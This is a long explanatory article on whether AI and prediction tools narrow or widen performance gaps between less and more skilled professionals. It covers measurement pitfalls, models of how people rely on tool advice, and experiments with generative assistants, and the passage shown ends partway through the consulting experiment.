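# Do algorithmic tools close the skill gap between less and more able professionals, and when do they widen it?

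## What a skill gap is and how studies measure it

A skill gap is the difference in performance between more and less able people doing the same work. For example, one call-centre agent might solve three customers' problems an hour while a colleague solves one and a half, or one radiologist might rarely miss a tumour while another misses several a year. Researchers have found that when a whole profession gets the same algorithmic tool, the gap sometimes shrinks and sometimes grows. It may shrink because the tool supplies what the weaker members lack, or grow because the stronger members make better use of it.

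Prediction tools and generative assistants differ in what they produce. A prediction tool gives a professional a score, forecast or diagnosis to use in a decision, such as the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The professional still decides, and may override the tool by departing from its recommendation. A generative assistant uses a language model to draft text, code or advice, and its draft can be the finished work. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave Argentine adults an assistant for a business problem, and 64% of the answers from people who used it contained a full copy-paste of its text. A weak writer can hand in a good draft without much judgement, the ability to tell good advice from bad and decide what to do with it, whereas a professional given only a score has more of the work left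 to do.

### From computers to AI assistants

For decades most economists expected new technology to favour skilled workers. Under this theory, called skill-biased technical change, technology raises the productivity of skilled workers more than that of others, so employers want relatively more skilled workers and bid up their pay. Computers seemed to fit the theory. They follow explicit instructions, so they took over routine work such as bookkeeping and data entry, while giving faster calculations and better data to analysts and managers, whose work can't be reduced to rules. *Long Run Changes in US Wage Structure*, by Goldin and Katz, describes computers as strongly complementing the abstract tasks of high-wage jobs. *Computing Inequality*, by Autor, Katz and Krueger, tracked the numbers and wages of US workers by education from 1940 to 1996. It found strong and persistent growth in the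 relative demand for college graduates, and faster upgrading of skills in the industries that used computers most.

Card and DiNardo (2002) reviewed the evidence for the theory in *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*. The fundamental problem they raised was that US wage inequality stabilised in the 1990s although computers kept improving. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, offer a version of the theory that allows for such changes. New technologies require a lot of skill at first and less as they age, so graduates' advantage depends on how fast new technologies arrive. On this view, a technology that favours experts today need not favour them in twenty years. In their model, the college premium (how much more graduates earn than other workers) rises by 32% and then starts to fall back in the 2010s.

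The first studies of generative assistants found that less skilled workers gained most, the opposite of what earlier computerisation had led people to expect. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, reported that an assistant for customer-support agents helped novices and low-skilled agents most, and they contrasted this with earlier computerisation. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that weaker writers gained most from ChatGPT in early 2023. A few later studies found the opposite, but MIT has since declared that it has no confidence in one of the best known, a study of materials scientists, according to Charter's *Who Does AI Help the Most*. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the wider literature, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) called the effect on inequality inconclusive. In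 their reading, novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, and the evidence on complex tasks is mixed.

The contrast with computers is less sharp than it sounds, because skill-biased technical change is a claim about pay and the demand for labour across an economy, whereas the studies of assistants mostly compare the output of people who already hold the same job. Both the claim and the studies' findings could be true of the same technology.

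### Who counts as less able

Most researchers in this field sort people by baseline performance, meaning how well they do the work before getting the tool. Others sort them by years of experience or by education. These measures are only loosely related, since some experienced people do worse work than newcomers. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a study of lung-cancer imaging, compared two radiologists who read scans with a model's help. The one with 26 years' experience became significantly more accurate, while the one with 15 years' experience, who had the higher baseline performance, did not. The model therefore helped the more skilled radiologist if skill is measured by experience, but the less skilled one if it is measured by baseline performance. Two people are too few to generalize from, but the same ambiguity can arise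 in a large study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore held experience constant when they estimated the effect of skill, and skill constant when they estimated the effect of experience.

The effect of education is hard to study within a single firm or occupation, because employers hire people with a fairly narrow range of schooling. Cruces and colleagues therefore went outside firms and recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45, some with little or no education beyond high school and others with most or all of a further degree. The assistant closed much of the gap between the two groups. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, seem to contradict this. They gave 1,041 British adults three text-based tasks and encouraged about half of them to use ChatGPT. In most cases, performance became more equal within occupations, but the gap between education groups did not narrow,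 and the gap between younger and older workers grew.

Cruces and colleagues suggest that findings on education differ because, in the British experiment, people with more schooling did no better than the rest when they worked without AI. There was therefore no education gap for AI to close. The British result is still informative about age and occupation, but it provides little evidence on whether AI can make up for missing schooling.

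### The gap and the share of it closed

To measure a gap, researchers take the average score of the more able group and subtract the average score of the less able group. They do this once for people without the tool and once for people with it. The share of the gap closed is then:

**share closed = (gap without the tool − gap with the tool) ÷ gap without the tool**

A share of 0% means the tool left the gap unchanged, and 100% means it closed the gap completely. A negative share means the gap widened, and a share above 100% means the less able group overtook the more able one. The numerator also equals the less able group's gain minus the more able group's gain, so a tool can help both groups and still widen the gap if the more able gain more.

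In the Argentine experiment, Cruces and colleagues expressed scores in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The more educated group scored 0.548 SD higher than the less educated group without the assistant and 0.139 SD higher with it. The gap fell by 0.409 SD, or about 75% (0.409 ÷ 0.548). With the assistant, scores were higher by 1.242 SD in the less educated group and 0.834 SD in the more educated group, a difference of 0.408 SD, which matches the fall in the gap except for rounding. The 75% is less exact than it looks, because the remaining gap could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

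A skill gap is also specific to the outcome measured, and this figure is only for the quality of the answer. The gap in speed showed no sign of narrowing. More educated participants finished 0.27 minutes sooner than less educated ones without the assistant and 0.83 minutes sooner with it, though that change could also be due to chance.

The measured change in a gap also depends on the unit. Suppose two groups score 20 points apart, the standard deviation (SD) of scores is 10, and a tool halves both numbers. The gap falls to 10 points, but a researcher who divides each gap by the SD at that time will get 2 SD both before and after, and will conclude that the gap did not change. Using one fixed SD throughout avoids this problem. Cruces and colleagues used the SD of the less educated participants who had no assistant.

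### How the numbers can mislead

A tool's effect on the skill gap can look different in percentages than in points. Suppose that a tool raises a novice's score from 40 to 56 and an expert's from 80 to 96. The novice's score rises by 40% and the expert's by only 20%, but each gains 16 points, so the gap stays at 40 points. If both scores had risen by 20%, the novice would have reached 48 and the expert 96, and the gap would have grown to 48 points.

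Test score gaps are usually safer to measure in points, because a mark of zero does not mean a complete absence of skill. Where the units matter in themselves, such as cases solved or money earned, a reader needs both the absolute and the proportional figures. Clancy's *Do Prediction Technologies Help Novices or Experts More?* describes a case from gold mining, based on research by Abhishek Nagaraj. From 1972, the Landsat programme made satellite images of the ground cheaply available, which helped mining companies predict where gold lay. On land where regulation and other institutional costs were low or moderate, senior firms gained more extra discoveries than junior firms. Junior firms had found less gold to begin with, so their gain was larger in proportion, and their share of all discoveries rose. The gap therefore widened by the formula above but narrowed by market share.

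Regression to the mean is harder to spot. People with unusually low or high scores tend to score nearer the average next time, with or without a tool. This happens because a score reflects both lasting skill and luck, such as a bad night's sleep, an awkward question, or a harsh grader. Suppose lasting differences in skill account for 60% of the variation in scores. Someone who scores 20 points below average has probably had bad luck as well as low skill, and on average the bad luck won't recur. The best guess for the retest is therefore 0.6 × 20, or 12 points below average, which is an 8-point improvement without any help. Someone who began 20 points above average will likewise tend to fall to 12 above. The gap between the two shrinks from 40 points to 24, and a researcher who introduced a tool between the tests could wrongly credit it with closing 40% of the gap.

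A randomised control group removes this error. The researcher tests everyone and then decides by lot who gets the tool. Chance spreads the earlier good and bad luck evenly across the two groups, so the drift towards the average is the same in both, and the comparison between them cancels it. Continue the example, with all scores measured against the average of people without the tool:

| Group on the first test | First test | Retest without the tool | Retest with the tool | Effect of the tool |
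|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | −20 | −12 | −5 | +7 |
| High scorers | +20 | +12 | +14 | +2 |
| Gap between them | 40 | 24 | 19 | −5 |

The tool closed about a fifth of the gap, which was 24 without it and 19 with it. A before-and-after comparison of the people with the tool overstates the effect, because their gap fell from 40 to 19, a little over half.

The drift toward the average can be large. Noy and Zhang gave each participant two writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT on the second. In the control group, which never used it, the correlation between the two grades was only 0.41. If grades had about the same spread both times, a writer who scored one point below average on the first task would score about 0.41 points below average on the second without ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.14. A researcher without a control group might have credited ChatGPT with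 erasing 86% of the initial differences. Compared with the control group, it erased about two-thirds of the differences that would have persisted, which is still a large effect.

Researchers can also measure baseline skill on one set of cases and the benefit of the tool on another, so that the same luck cannot affect both measurements. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that weaker radiologists seemed to gain more from AI when both measurements used the same cases, but the link was no longer statistically significant when the cases were separate. Sorting people by education also avoids the problem, because luck on the test doesn't affect how much education they have.

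A ceiling on scores produces convergence more mechanically. Suppose a test has a maximum of 100, novices score 60 and experts 95, and a tool adds 30 points to anyone's work. Novices rise to 90, but experts can rise only to 100. The gap falls from 35 points to 10, so the tool appears to have closed 71% of it, although it improved everyone's work equally. If experts already score near the maximum, the test must show convergence when the tool helps novices and doesn't harm experts. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* raises a ceiling as one possible reason why the better of the two radiologists did not improve.

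The obvious way to check for a ceiling effect is to count how many people score near the top of the scale. In the Argentine experiment, about 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated scored between 9.75 and 10 out of 10 with the assistant. Cruces and colleagues conclude that bunching near the perfect score does not explain their result. That seems right for most of the result, though the ceiling may have slightly reduced the measured gain of the more educated group, since a fifth of them scored in that range. Some ceilings are part of the job itself. An expert cannot reset a customer's password any better than a novice who resets it successfully, so convergence on that task is real. Convergence is misleading when the work could be better than the top mark requires.

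### Performance, unaided skill and pay

Even a well-measured gap covers only the outcome the researchers chose to measure, and performance with the tool, unaided skill and pay can move in different directions. Performance with the tool is the quality or speed of work while the tool is available. Unaided skill is what a person can do without it. Pay depends on both, and on many other factors.

Cruces and colleagues measured the first two in one sitting. Straight after the business task, they removed the assistant and asked people questions about the problem. More educated people scored 0.300 SD higher than less educated people among those who had never had access to the assistant, and 0.200 SD higher among those who had. The difference between the gaps could easily be chance (p = 0.398), so the strong convergence during the task did not clearly carry over to what people could do alone a few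 minutes later. Because the questions covered the same material as the task, they test what people took in and cannot show whether anyone became a better problem-solver.

A narrower performance gap may not narrow the gap in pay, because a firm may respond to better novices by hiring more of them, paying experts less, or employing fewer people altogether. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, questions the common inference that narrower performance gaps lead to lower economic inequality, and most of the experiments used to support it contain no evidence on earnings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that they could not observe wages.

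Wage data rarely isolate the effect of the tool. Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) reports an estimate by José Azar, Mireia Gine and Javier Sanz-Espín that the US college premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026. If these figures are in logarithms, as is usual, graduates went from earning about 87% more than other workers to about 78% more. The economists link roughly 28% of the fall to slower wage growth in occupations highly exposed to AI, but describe the pattern as noncausal. According to the blog, AI is not driving the change. *New Technologies and Inequality* (2025) gives reason for caution about attributing the fall to AI, since it dates the premium's levelling-off and modest reversal from 2010, long before generative assistants were in use at work. The premium also compares graduates with non-graduates across the whole economy,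 so it could keep falling while pay within law or medicine grew more unequal.

### What each kind of study can show

An experiment in which researchers randomly choose who gets the tool can show what the tool causes, but only for the people and tasks studied. Over 70% of the experimental studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. A staggered rollout, in which a firm gives the tool to some workers months before others, can show its effect on real work over a longer period, provided that the early and late groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. A usage record, such as a log of which programmers accept a tool's suggestions, can show who uses the tool and how their work compares with other people's. But it is hard to tell whether the tool caused any difference, because people choose whether and how to use it, and those who do may have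 been faster or more ambitious from the start.

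## Why a tool could narrow or widen the gap: the models

The simplest model treats a tool as a second opinion. A worker estimates something, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and the tool produces its own estimate. Both contain errors, but if the errors are unrelated they partly cancel, so a suitably weighted average of the two is more accurate than either alone. This alone can explain why novices might gain most. Explaining how a tool could widen the gap requires another assumption, usually that people differ in how well they use the advice.

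### The tool as a second source of information

Statisticians measure the size of an estimate's errors by their variance, which is the average squared error if the estimate is not systematically too high or too low. Precision is one divided by the variance. A worker with precision p therefore has an error variance of 1/p, and a tool with precision q has one of 1/q. The most accurate average weights each estimate in proportion to its precision, so the tool gets a weight of q/(p + q). The two precisions then add up:

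**variance with the tool = 1 ÷ (p + q)**

Suppose the novice has a precision of 1, and the expert and the tool each have a precision of 4.

| | Novice | Expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance alone | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Best weight on the tool | 80% | 50% | |
| Error variance with the tool | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

The tool closes 90% of the gap in variance. The expert gains too, but had much less error to remove. With other numbers, any informative tool still narrows the gap in variance if everyone weights the advice correctly, and a more precise tool narrows it further. But the tool adds 4 to each person's precision, so a researcher who measured performance by precision instead of variance would find a gap of 3 both before and after.

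The model assumes that the estimates have no systematic bias and that workers' errors are unrelated to the tool's. Above all, it assumes that workers weight the advice correctly, which requires them to know how accurate they and the tool are. Giving the tool too little weight is a fairly harmless mistake, because in this model a worker does better with the tool than alone at any weight above zero and below twice the correct one.

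Giving the tool's advice too much weight can make estimates worse, which can narrow or widen the gap. Suppose the tool has a precision of only 1, and both people average their own estimate with the tool's. This is the right weighting for the novice, whose variance falls from 1 to 0.5. But the expert should have given the tool only 20% of the weight, and the expert's variance rises from 0.25 to about 0.31. The gap falls from 0.75 to 0.19, below the 0.30 that correct weighting would have produced, because the expert has got worse. If the tool's precision is instead 0.5 and the novice simply adopts its answer, the novice's variance doubles to 2. If the expert weights the advice correctly, the gap grows from 0.75 to about 1.78.

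Real professionals do get the weights wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays to assess, with and without AI predictions. The predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet access to them did not improve diagnosis on average. In the model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same X-ray. In the paper's theory, the first mistake alone would still leave the advice helpful, as in the example above, but the second can make it harmful because the radiologist counts the same evidence twice.

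Shared errors also limit what even a perfect user can gain. If the expert's and the tool's errors had a correlation of 0.5, the expert's variance would fall only from 0.25 to about 0.19, half the improvement in the table. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) estimated such correlations from 4,800 distorted photographs that both people and image classifiers had labelled. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, and about 0.7 between two people. A tool can therefore improve a person's judgments more than an equally accurate colleague can.

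In the same data, a person paired with a machine beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines only when the person and the machine were fairly close in accuracy. This suggests that a novice has little to add to a far better tool. In the worked example, the novice's opinion deserves only a fifth of the weight. Steyvers and colleagues combined the answers by formula, so their result shows how much information the answers contain, and real users may use less of it.

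### Judging whether the advice is right

Many tools give an answer that can't be averaged with anything, such as a diagnosis or a line of code. The user has to accept it or override it. Let t be the share of cases in which the tool is right, a the chance that the user keeps the right answer in those cases, and c the chance that the user corrects the tool when it is wrong. Then:

**accuracy with the tool = t × a + (1 − t) × c**

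*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice and over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. A low a reflects under-reliance and a low c mostly reflects over-reliance, although someone can also reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one. Both a and c can be measured. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) calculates close counterparts of them from the cases in which a language model's advice differs from the person's first answer.

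Suppose that, working alone, a novice is right 60% of the time and an expert 80%. With the tool, the novice follows 95% of its correct advice and corrects 5% of its wrong advice. The expert follows 98% of the correct advice and corrects 50% of the wrong advice.

| Tool's accuracy | Novice with the tool | Expert with the tool | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60% | 80% | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | 74% | 24 |
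| 60% | 59% | 78.8% | 19.8 |
| 70% | 68% | 83.6% | 15.6 |
| 85% | 81.5% | 90.8% | 9.3 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95.6% | 5.1 |
| 100% | 95% | 98% | 3 |

When the tool is right, the two people are 3 points apart (98 − 95). When it is wrong, they are 45 points apart (50 − 5). The overall gap is the average of these two figures, weighted by how often the tool is right and wrong. It is narrower than the original 20 points if the tool is right more than about 60% of the time, and wider if the tool is right less often than that.

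At 50% accuracy, the tool makes both people do worse than they would alone because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's answer even when it is wrong. If the tool's mistakes fell on cases of ordinary difficulty, the novice would get 60% of those cases right alone but only 5% after reading the tool's answer. The expert would drop from 80% to 50% on the same cases. In this example the gap widens only when both people do worse than before, so an employer who measured accuracy would have good reason to withdraw the tool.

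A good tool can also widen the gap if novices distrust it. When the novice accepts only 75% of the tool's correct advice and the other numbers are unchanged, a tool that is 85% accurate raises the novice's score to 64.5%. The expert again scores 90.8%. The tool helps both, but the gap grows to about 26 points.

The weakest assumption here is that a and c stay the same whatever the tool's accuracy. People who saw a tool fail half the time would probably learn to ignore it, which would move both professionals back towards their unaided scores and the gap back towards 20 points. People who had used a 95% accurate tool for a year might stop checking it, so that c fell as t rose. The example also leaves out the kind of mistakes the tool makes. The expert's advantage in correcting the tool will be small if it fails on hard cases that experts also get wrong, and large if it fails on cases that look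 easy to anyone with training.

As the tool approaches perfection, the gap shrinks to the 3 points that come from rejecting right advice, and human involvement starts to reduce accuracy. With these numbers, the novice is less accurate than the tool alone whenever the tool is right more than half the time. The expert improves on the tool until it is right about 96% of the time, after which the expert's overrides introduce more errors than they correct. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can improve their results simply by always following a tool that is more accurate than they are, and asks why, without legal or ethical reasons, a person should then be involved at all. The gap narrows here because neither person contributes much. If the few remaining errors are serious, the 45-point difference in catching them could matter more than the average score.

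### Skills a tool replaces and skills it rewards

The two models so far describe a worker who receives an answer, but much professional work also involves deciding what to do. Economists call a tool a substitute for a skill if people with less of the skill gain more from the tool, and a complement to it if people with more of the skill gain more. For example, a spelling checker is a substitute for knowing how to spell, while a fast statistics package is a complement to knowing which question to ask of the data.

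*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) separates two meanings of "judgement" that people often confuse. The first is setting goals and deciding what counts as success, and the second is being able to evaluate output. The chance c of correcting wrong advice belongs to the second. The best-known economic model of substitution and complementarity is mostly about the first kind, deciding what is worth doing.

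Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, model a worker who improves a piece of work in rounds, such as a designer refining a product. In each round the worker either spots an opportunity for improvement or stops. Having spotted one, the worker chooses how much effort to spend on it, and the attempt succeeds or fails. The model contains three abilities:

- **Implementation skill** makes each unit of effort more likely to succeed.
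- **Opportunity judgement** is the chance of spotting something to improve.
- **Payoff judgement** is the chance of getting value from a success, for example by knowing which treatment follows from a correct diagnosis.

Agrawal and colleagues model a tool that makes success more likely or effort less burdensome, but also reduces the benefit of an extra unit of effort relative to its burden. They prove that a worker with such a tool exerts less effort and still gets more net value from the work. The gain is larger for people with good opportunity judgement, because they use the tool in more rounds. If the tool does the same job as implementation skill, the gain is smaller for people who already implement well. Good payoff judgement normally makes the gain larger, since a better diagnosis is of little use to a doctor who can't identify a treatment. But if the tool leads people to cut their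 effort so much that success becomes less likely, those who can make the most of a success gain less from it.

To study inequality, the paper chooses specific formulas, under which the value of a person's work is:

**V = Γ × (α²Δ²s/4 + θ/s)**

Here Γ is roughly the number of improvements the person can expect to attempt, α is payoff judgement, Δ is the value of a success, s is implementation skill and θ is the quality of the tool. The term θ/s is the tool's contribution to each attempt, and it is twice as large for someone with half the skill. Γ multiplies the whole expression, so people who spot more opportunities get that contribution more often.

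A numerical example shows the two forces by comparing four workers before and after they get a tool of quality 0.2. With αΔ equal to 2 for everyone, the bracket becomes s + θ/s.

| Implementation skill (s) | Opportunities (Γ) | Value without the tool | Value with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

The tool narrows the gap between people with equal opportunity judgement, from 1.0 to 0.6 in the top two rows. It widens the gap between people with equal implementation skill, from 1.0 to 1.8 between the first and third rows. The gap between the best and worst of the four stays at 3.0. The two middle workers have the same baseline performance, but the better implementer gains 0.4 from the tool and the one with better judgement gains 1.6. Most empirical studies sort people by baseline performance, which combines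 the skill that the tool replaces and the skill that it makes more valuable.

Agrawal and colleagues also show that inequality can follow a U-shape, first falling and later rising as the tool improves, if people differ enough in implementation skill compared with opportunity judgement. They use this to explain why computers raised inequality while early studies of AI mostly found convergence. They suggest that AI may still be in the phase where inequality falls.

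The downward part is more reliable than the upward part, because the formula for V holds only while everyone exerts some effort. For two people with equal judgement and skills of 0.5 and 1, the formula implies that they draw level when θ reaches 0.5, after which the less skilled one moves ahead and a new gap opens. By then, however, the formula requires the less skilled person's effort to be −0.5, which is impossible. If effort stops at zero instead, the two converge. Any later rise in inequality therefore has to come from differences in judgement, which can produce one. With four workers like those in the table, but with Γ at 5 and 6 instead of 2 and 4, the variance falls from about 2.0 without a tool to a low of about 0.6 near θ = 0.45, then rises to 1.0 at θ = 1, where implementation skill no longer matters and people differ only in opportunity judgement.

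These formulas have another odd consequence, which Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. The tool's help and the fall in effort cancel exactly, so the chance of success on each attempt doesn't change, and workers take the whole benefit as saved effort. A study of such workers would find that they converge in time spent but not in success rates. The paper also treats V as a stand-in for wages, so it doesn't address how firms would respond.

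A larger problem is that the theory can explain almost any result after the fact. Researchers can attribute a narrowing gap to implementation skill having varied more than judgement, and a widening gap to the reverse. Testing the theory requires measuring the two abilities separately, which Agrawal and colleagues say few studies have done.

Whether AI replaces a person's skill may also depend on how skilled that person is. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) considers a case in which AI replaces people of intermediate ability, while basic literacy in the subject stays useful for operating and overseeing the tool, and advanced expertise still earns a premium. If that is right, comparing a low-skill group with a high-skill group could miss the people in the middle, who are the most affected.

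### Effort, and skills that drift apart

All these models hold skill fixed. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) allows people to gain skill by making an effort and lose it when they don't. In this model, output depends on the sum of effort and a contribution from skill and the tool, with diminishing returns. People find effort burdensome, so they stop when the benefit of a little more no longer outweighs the burden. If skill is fixed and the tool is perfectly reliable, improving the tool lets people make less effort and never reduces output.

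That changes when the tool sometimes fails and people have to decide how hard to work before they know whether it has. Suppose a finished task is worth 1 and requires an input of 1. Skill supplies 0.2 of this for a less skilled worker and 0.6 for a more skilled one, and each unit of effort reduces the worker's payoff by 0.3. Without a tool, both make up the difference with effort and finish the task. Now add a tool that does the whole task 80% of the time and contributes nothing otherwise. Only the more skilled worker can tell when it has failed.

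| | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Effort without the tool | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Output without the tool | 1 | 1 |
| Average effort with the tool | 0 | 0.08 |
| Average output with the tool | 0.84 | 1 |

The less skilled worker stops trying because trying would help in only 20% of cases, which does not justify 0.3 in effort. This choice is sensible for the worker, who loses 0.16 in output but saves 0.24 in effort, but it creates an output gap where none existed. The more skilled worker steps in only when needed, so the same effort achieves more.

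A less reliable tool would have produced better work in this example. If it succeeded 65% of the time, effort would be useful in 35% of cases, so the less skilled worker would do the task in full and both workers would have an output of 1. The gap jumps from zero to 0.24 as reliability passes 70%, then shrinks back to zero as the tool approaches perfection. In the earlier model of right and wrong advice, where checking habits were fixed, a more accurate tool always narrowed the gap. One of the main differences between these theories is therefore whether people adjust their checking to the tool's reliability. Aouad and colleagues find a similar fall in output when a tool with fixed reliability becomes more capable, though only if returns diminish at an accelerating rate.

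The long-run result follows from the effort figures. Without the tool, the less skilled worker puts in more effort than the more skilled one and so has more chance to learn and catch up. With the tool, the less skilled worker, who most needs practice, gets none, while the more skilled one can spot the tool's failures and keeps practising on them. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) likewise describes how deferring to advice that is usually right is rational in each decision but removes the practice that builds expertise.

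Aouad and colleagues model a career as movement up and down a ladder of skill levels. People climb faster when they exert more effort, and they slip back at a constant rate. Suppose there are three levels, and only people on the middle and top levels can recognise the tool's failures. Suppose also that people on the bottom level, who exert no effort, climb half as fast as people slip back, and that those on the middle level, who exert some, climb twice as fast as people slip back. The population then settles at 40% on the bottom level, 20% in the middle and 40% at the top, a pattern Aouad and colleagues call skill polarisation. If everyone were equally good at checking the tool, the distribution would have a single peak.

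The general theorem is weaker than this example may suggest. It shows that, under certain conditions and with a sufficiently capable tool, there is some rate of forgetting and some set of skill levels for which the population splits. It does not estimate how likely that is in any real profession. The proof also relies on one simple production formula, in which output rises in a straight line and then levels off. The two peaks could also be close together, so a split does not necessarily mean a wide gap.

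In the model, average output can also fall in the long run, even if the tool helps people at every skill level. Suppose low-skilled people produce 10 units and high-skilled people 20, and a better tool adds 2 to each. If the share of high-skilled people drops from 60% to 30% because everyone practises less, the average falls from 16 to 15. Aouad and colleagues show that this happens only if skill responds strongly enough to the loss of effort and fades fast enough. They expect it more for new and advanced skills, such as using an unfamiliar programming library, than for basic ones that people rarely forget. Output can fall even when people foresee the damage to their own skills. A related model by Michael Caosun and Sinan Aral also produces a fall in output and a split in skills, but doesn't treat effort as a separate choice.

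### What the models predict

The most direct test is to separate cases where the tool was right from cases where it was wrong. If differences in judgement drive the results, the skill gap should be small when the tool is right and large when it is wrong, and an average over both will mainly reflect how often the tool was right. Experimenters can also vary the tool's accuracy at random to test how people use its advice. If people weight the advice correctly, the gap in errors should narrow at every level of accuracy. If their checking habits are fixed, the gap should widen when accuracy is below some threshold. If they check less as the tool improves, the gap could be widest when the tool is good enough to trust but still wrong fairly often.

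Agrawal and colleagues' model predicts that a tool will narrow the gap where someone else has already decided what needs doing, as when a customer brings a specific problem to a call centre. Tools should widen the gap more often in open-ended work, where people have to find the problem themselves. The model also predicts that two people with the same baseline performance will gain different amounts if one is good at carrying out tasks and the other at choosing them. If people who are poor at spotting opportunities gained the most from tools in open-ended work, that would count against the model.

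The theory of effort predicts that less skilled people will cut the time they spend checking by more than skilled people do, and that their unaided skill will fall further behind over months or years. Many experiments don't record these outcomes. An hour-long experiment can test the first prediction but not the second, which requires repeated tests without the tool on people who have worked with it long enough to get out of practice.

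## Experiments with generative AI on set tasks

In a set-task experiment, everyone does the same piece of work, such as a press release or a business case, and researchers randomly choose who may use an AI assistant. The researchers also choose the problem, so participants don't have to work out what is worth doing. Agrawal and colleagues' model predicts that a tool will narrow the skill gap under these conditions, and in most of the best-known experiments it did. But how much the gap narrowed depends on whether the researchers measured quality or speed, and in a few trials it stayed the same or grew.

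### Writing tasks and law exams

Noy and Zhang ran their experiment in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Their 453 participants were college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each did two tasks resembling their everyday work, such as a press release or a delicate email, and half were given ChatGPT for the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and the grade on the first task served as the measure of ability. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised average quality by 18%, according to MIT News's report on the version published in *Science*.

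Writers with a low first grade gained one to two points on the second task when they used ChatGPT, while those with a high first grade roughly kept it. Keeping a high grade is a small gain, because regression to the mean would otherwise be expected to lower it.

The two gains are rough estimates based on the average gain of 0.45 SD and the two correlations given earlier (0.41 and 0.14). The table assumes that first and second grades are linearly related and that grades have the same spread in both groups. All figures are in SD from the average of people without ChatGPT.

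| First task | Second task without ChatGPT | Second task with ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD below average | −0.41 | +0.31 | 0.72 |
| 1 SD above average | +0.41 | +0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gap | 0.82 | 0.28 | |

On this estimate, both writers gained, but the weaker one gained about four times as much as the stronger one. Two graders of the same text agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.44), so the first grade is a rough measure of ability, though this noise makes the comparison less clear in both groups.

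ChatGPT didn't narrow the gap in speed between weak and strong writers, because both saved about ten minutes. A strong writer who would have needed 27 minutes, the average without ChatGPT, could finish in 17 and do nearly 60% more tasks in a day. Writers at both ends of the ability range could therefore produce much more, but the gains in grades went mostly to the weaker ones.

Grades converged largely because people handed in ChatGPT's work. A third of the participants with access said they submitted its first output unedited. Another 53% said they edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text. Those who spent longer didn't get better grades. Noy and Zhang also gave the graders raw ChatGPT output, and participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher than the raw output did.

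If people submit the tool's draft unchanged, they all get the same score. Suppose the draft is worth 5 points. Someone who would have scored 3 alone gains 2, someone who would have scored 5 gains nothing, and someone who would have scored 6 loses 1. The last person would do better to ignore the draft, but they have to recognize that their own work is better.

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* that the legal scholars Choi and Schwarcz found that AI assistance on law exams helped the weakest students enormously, while stronger students did worse. This is a mixed result, because the gap narrowed partly through the decline of good students. Regression to the mean could also explain some of that decline. The result also depends on the model, because as its own exam score rises, fewer students would outscore it unaided and so do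 worse by copying its answers.

### Consultants and the jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a firm that hires only about 1% of its applicants. Even the lower half of this sample would count as highly skilled almost anywhere else. Each consultant first did a baseline task alone. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with the spring 2023 version of GPT-4, or with the same version and a short training in how to prompt it.

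The experiment is best known for the idea of a "jagged frontier". Of two tasks that look equally hard to a person, a model may do one easily and fail at the other, and users cannot easily tell which is which. To test this, the researchers worked with BCG to design a set of tasks that GPT-4 could do well and a separate task that it would get wrong without a lot of guidance, and gave them to different groups of consultants.

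For the work inside the frontier, 385 consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Graders scored their answers from 1 to 10. The average score was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4, and 5.86 with both GPT-4 and training. According to Cruces and colleagues, consultants in the lower half on the baseline task improved by about 43%, compared with 17% for those in the upper half.

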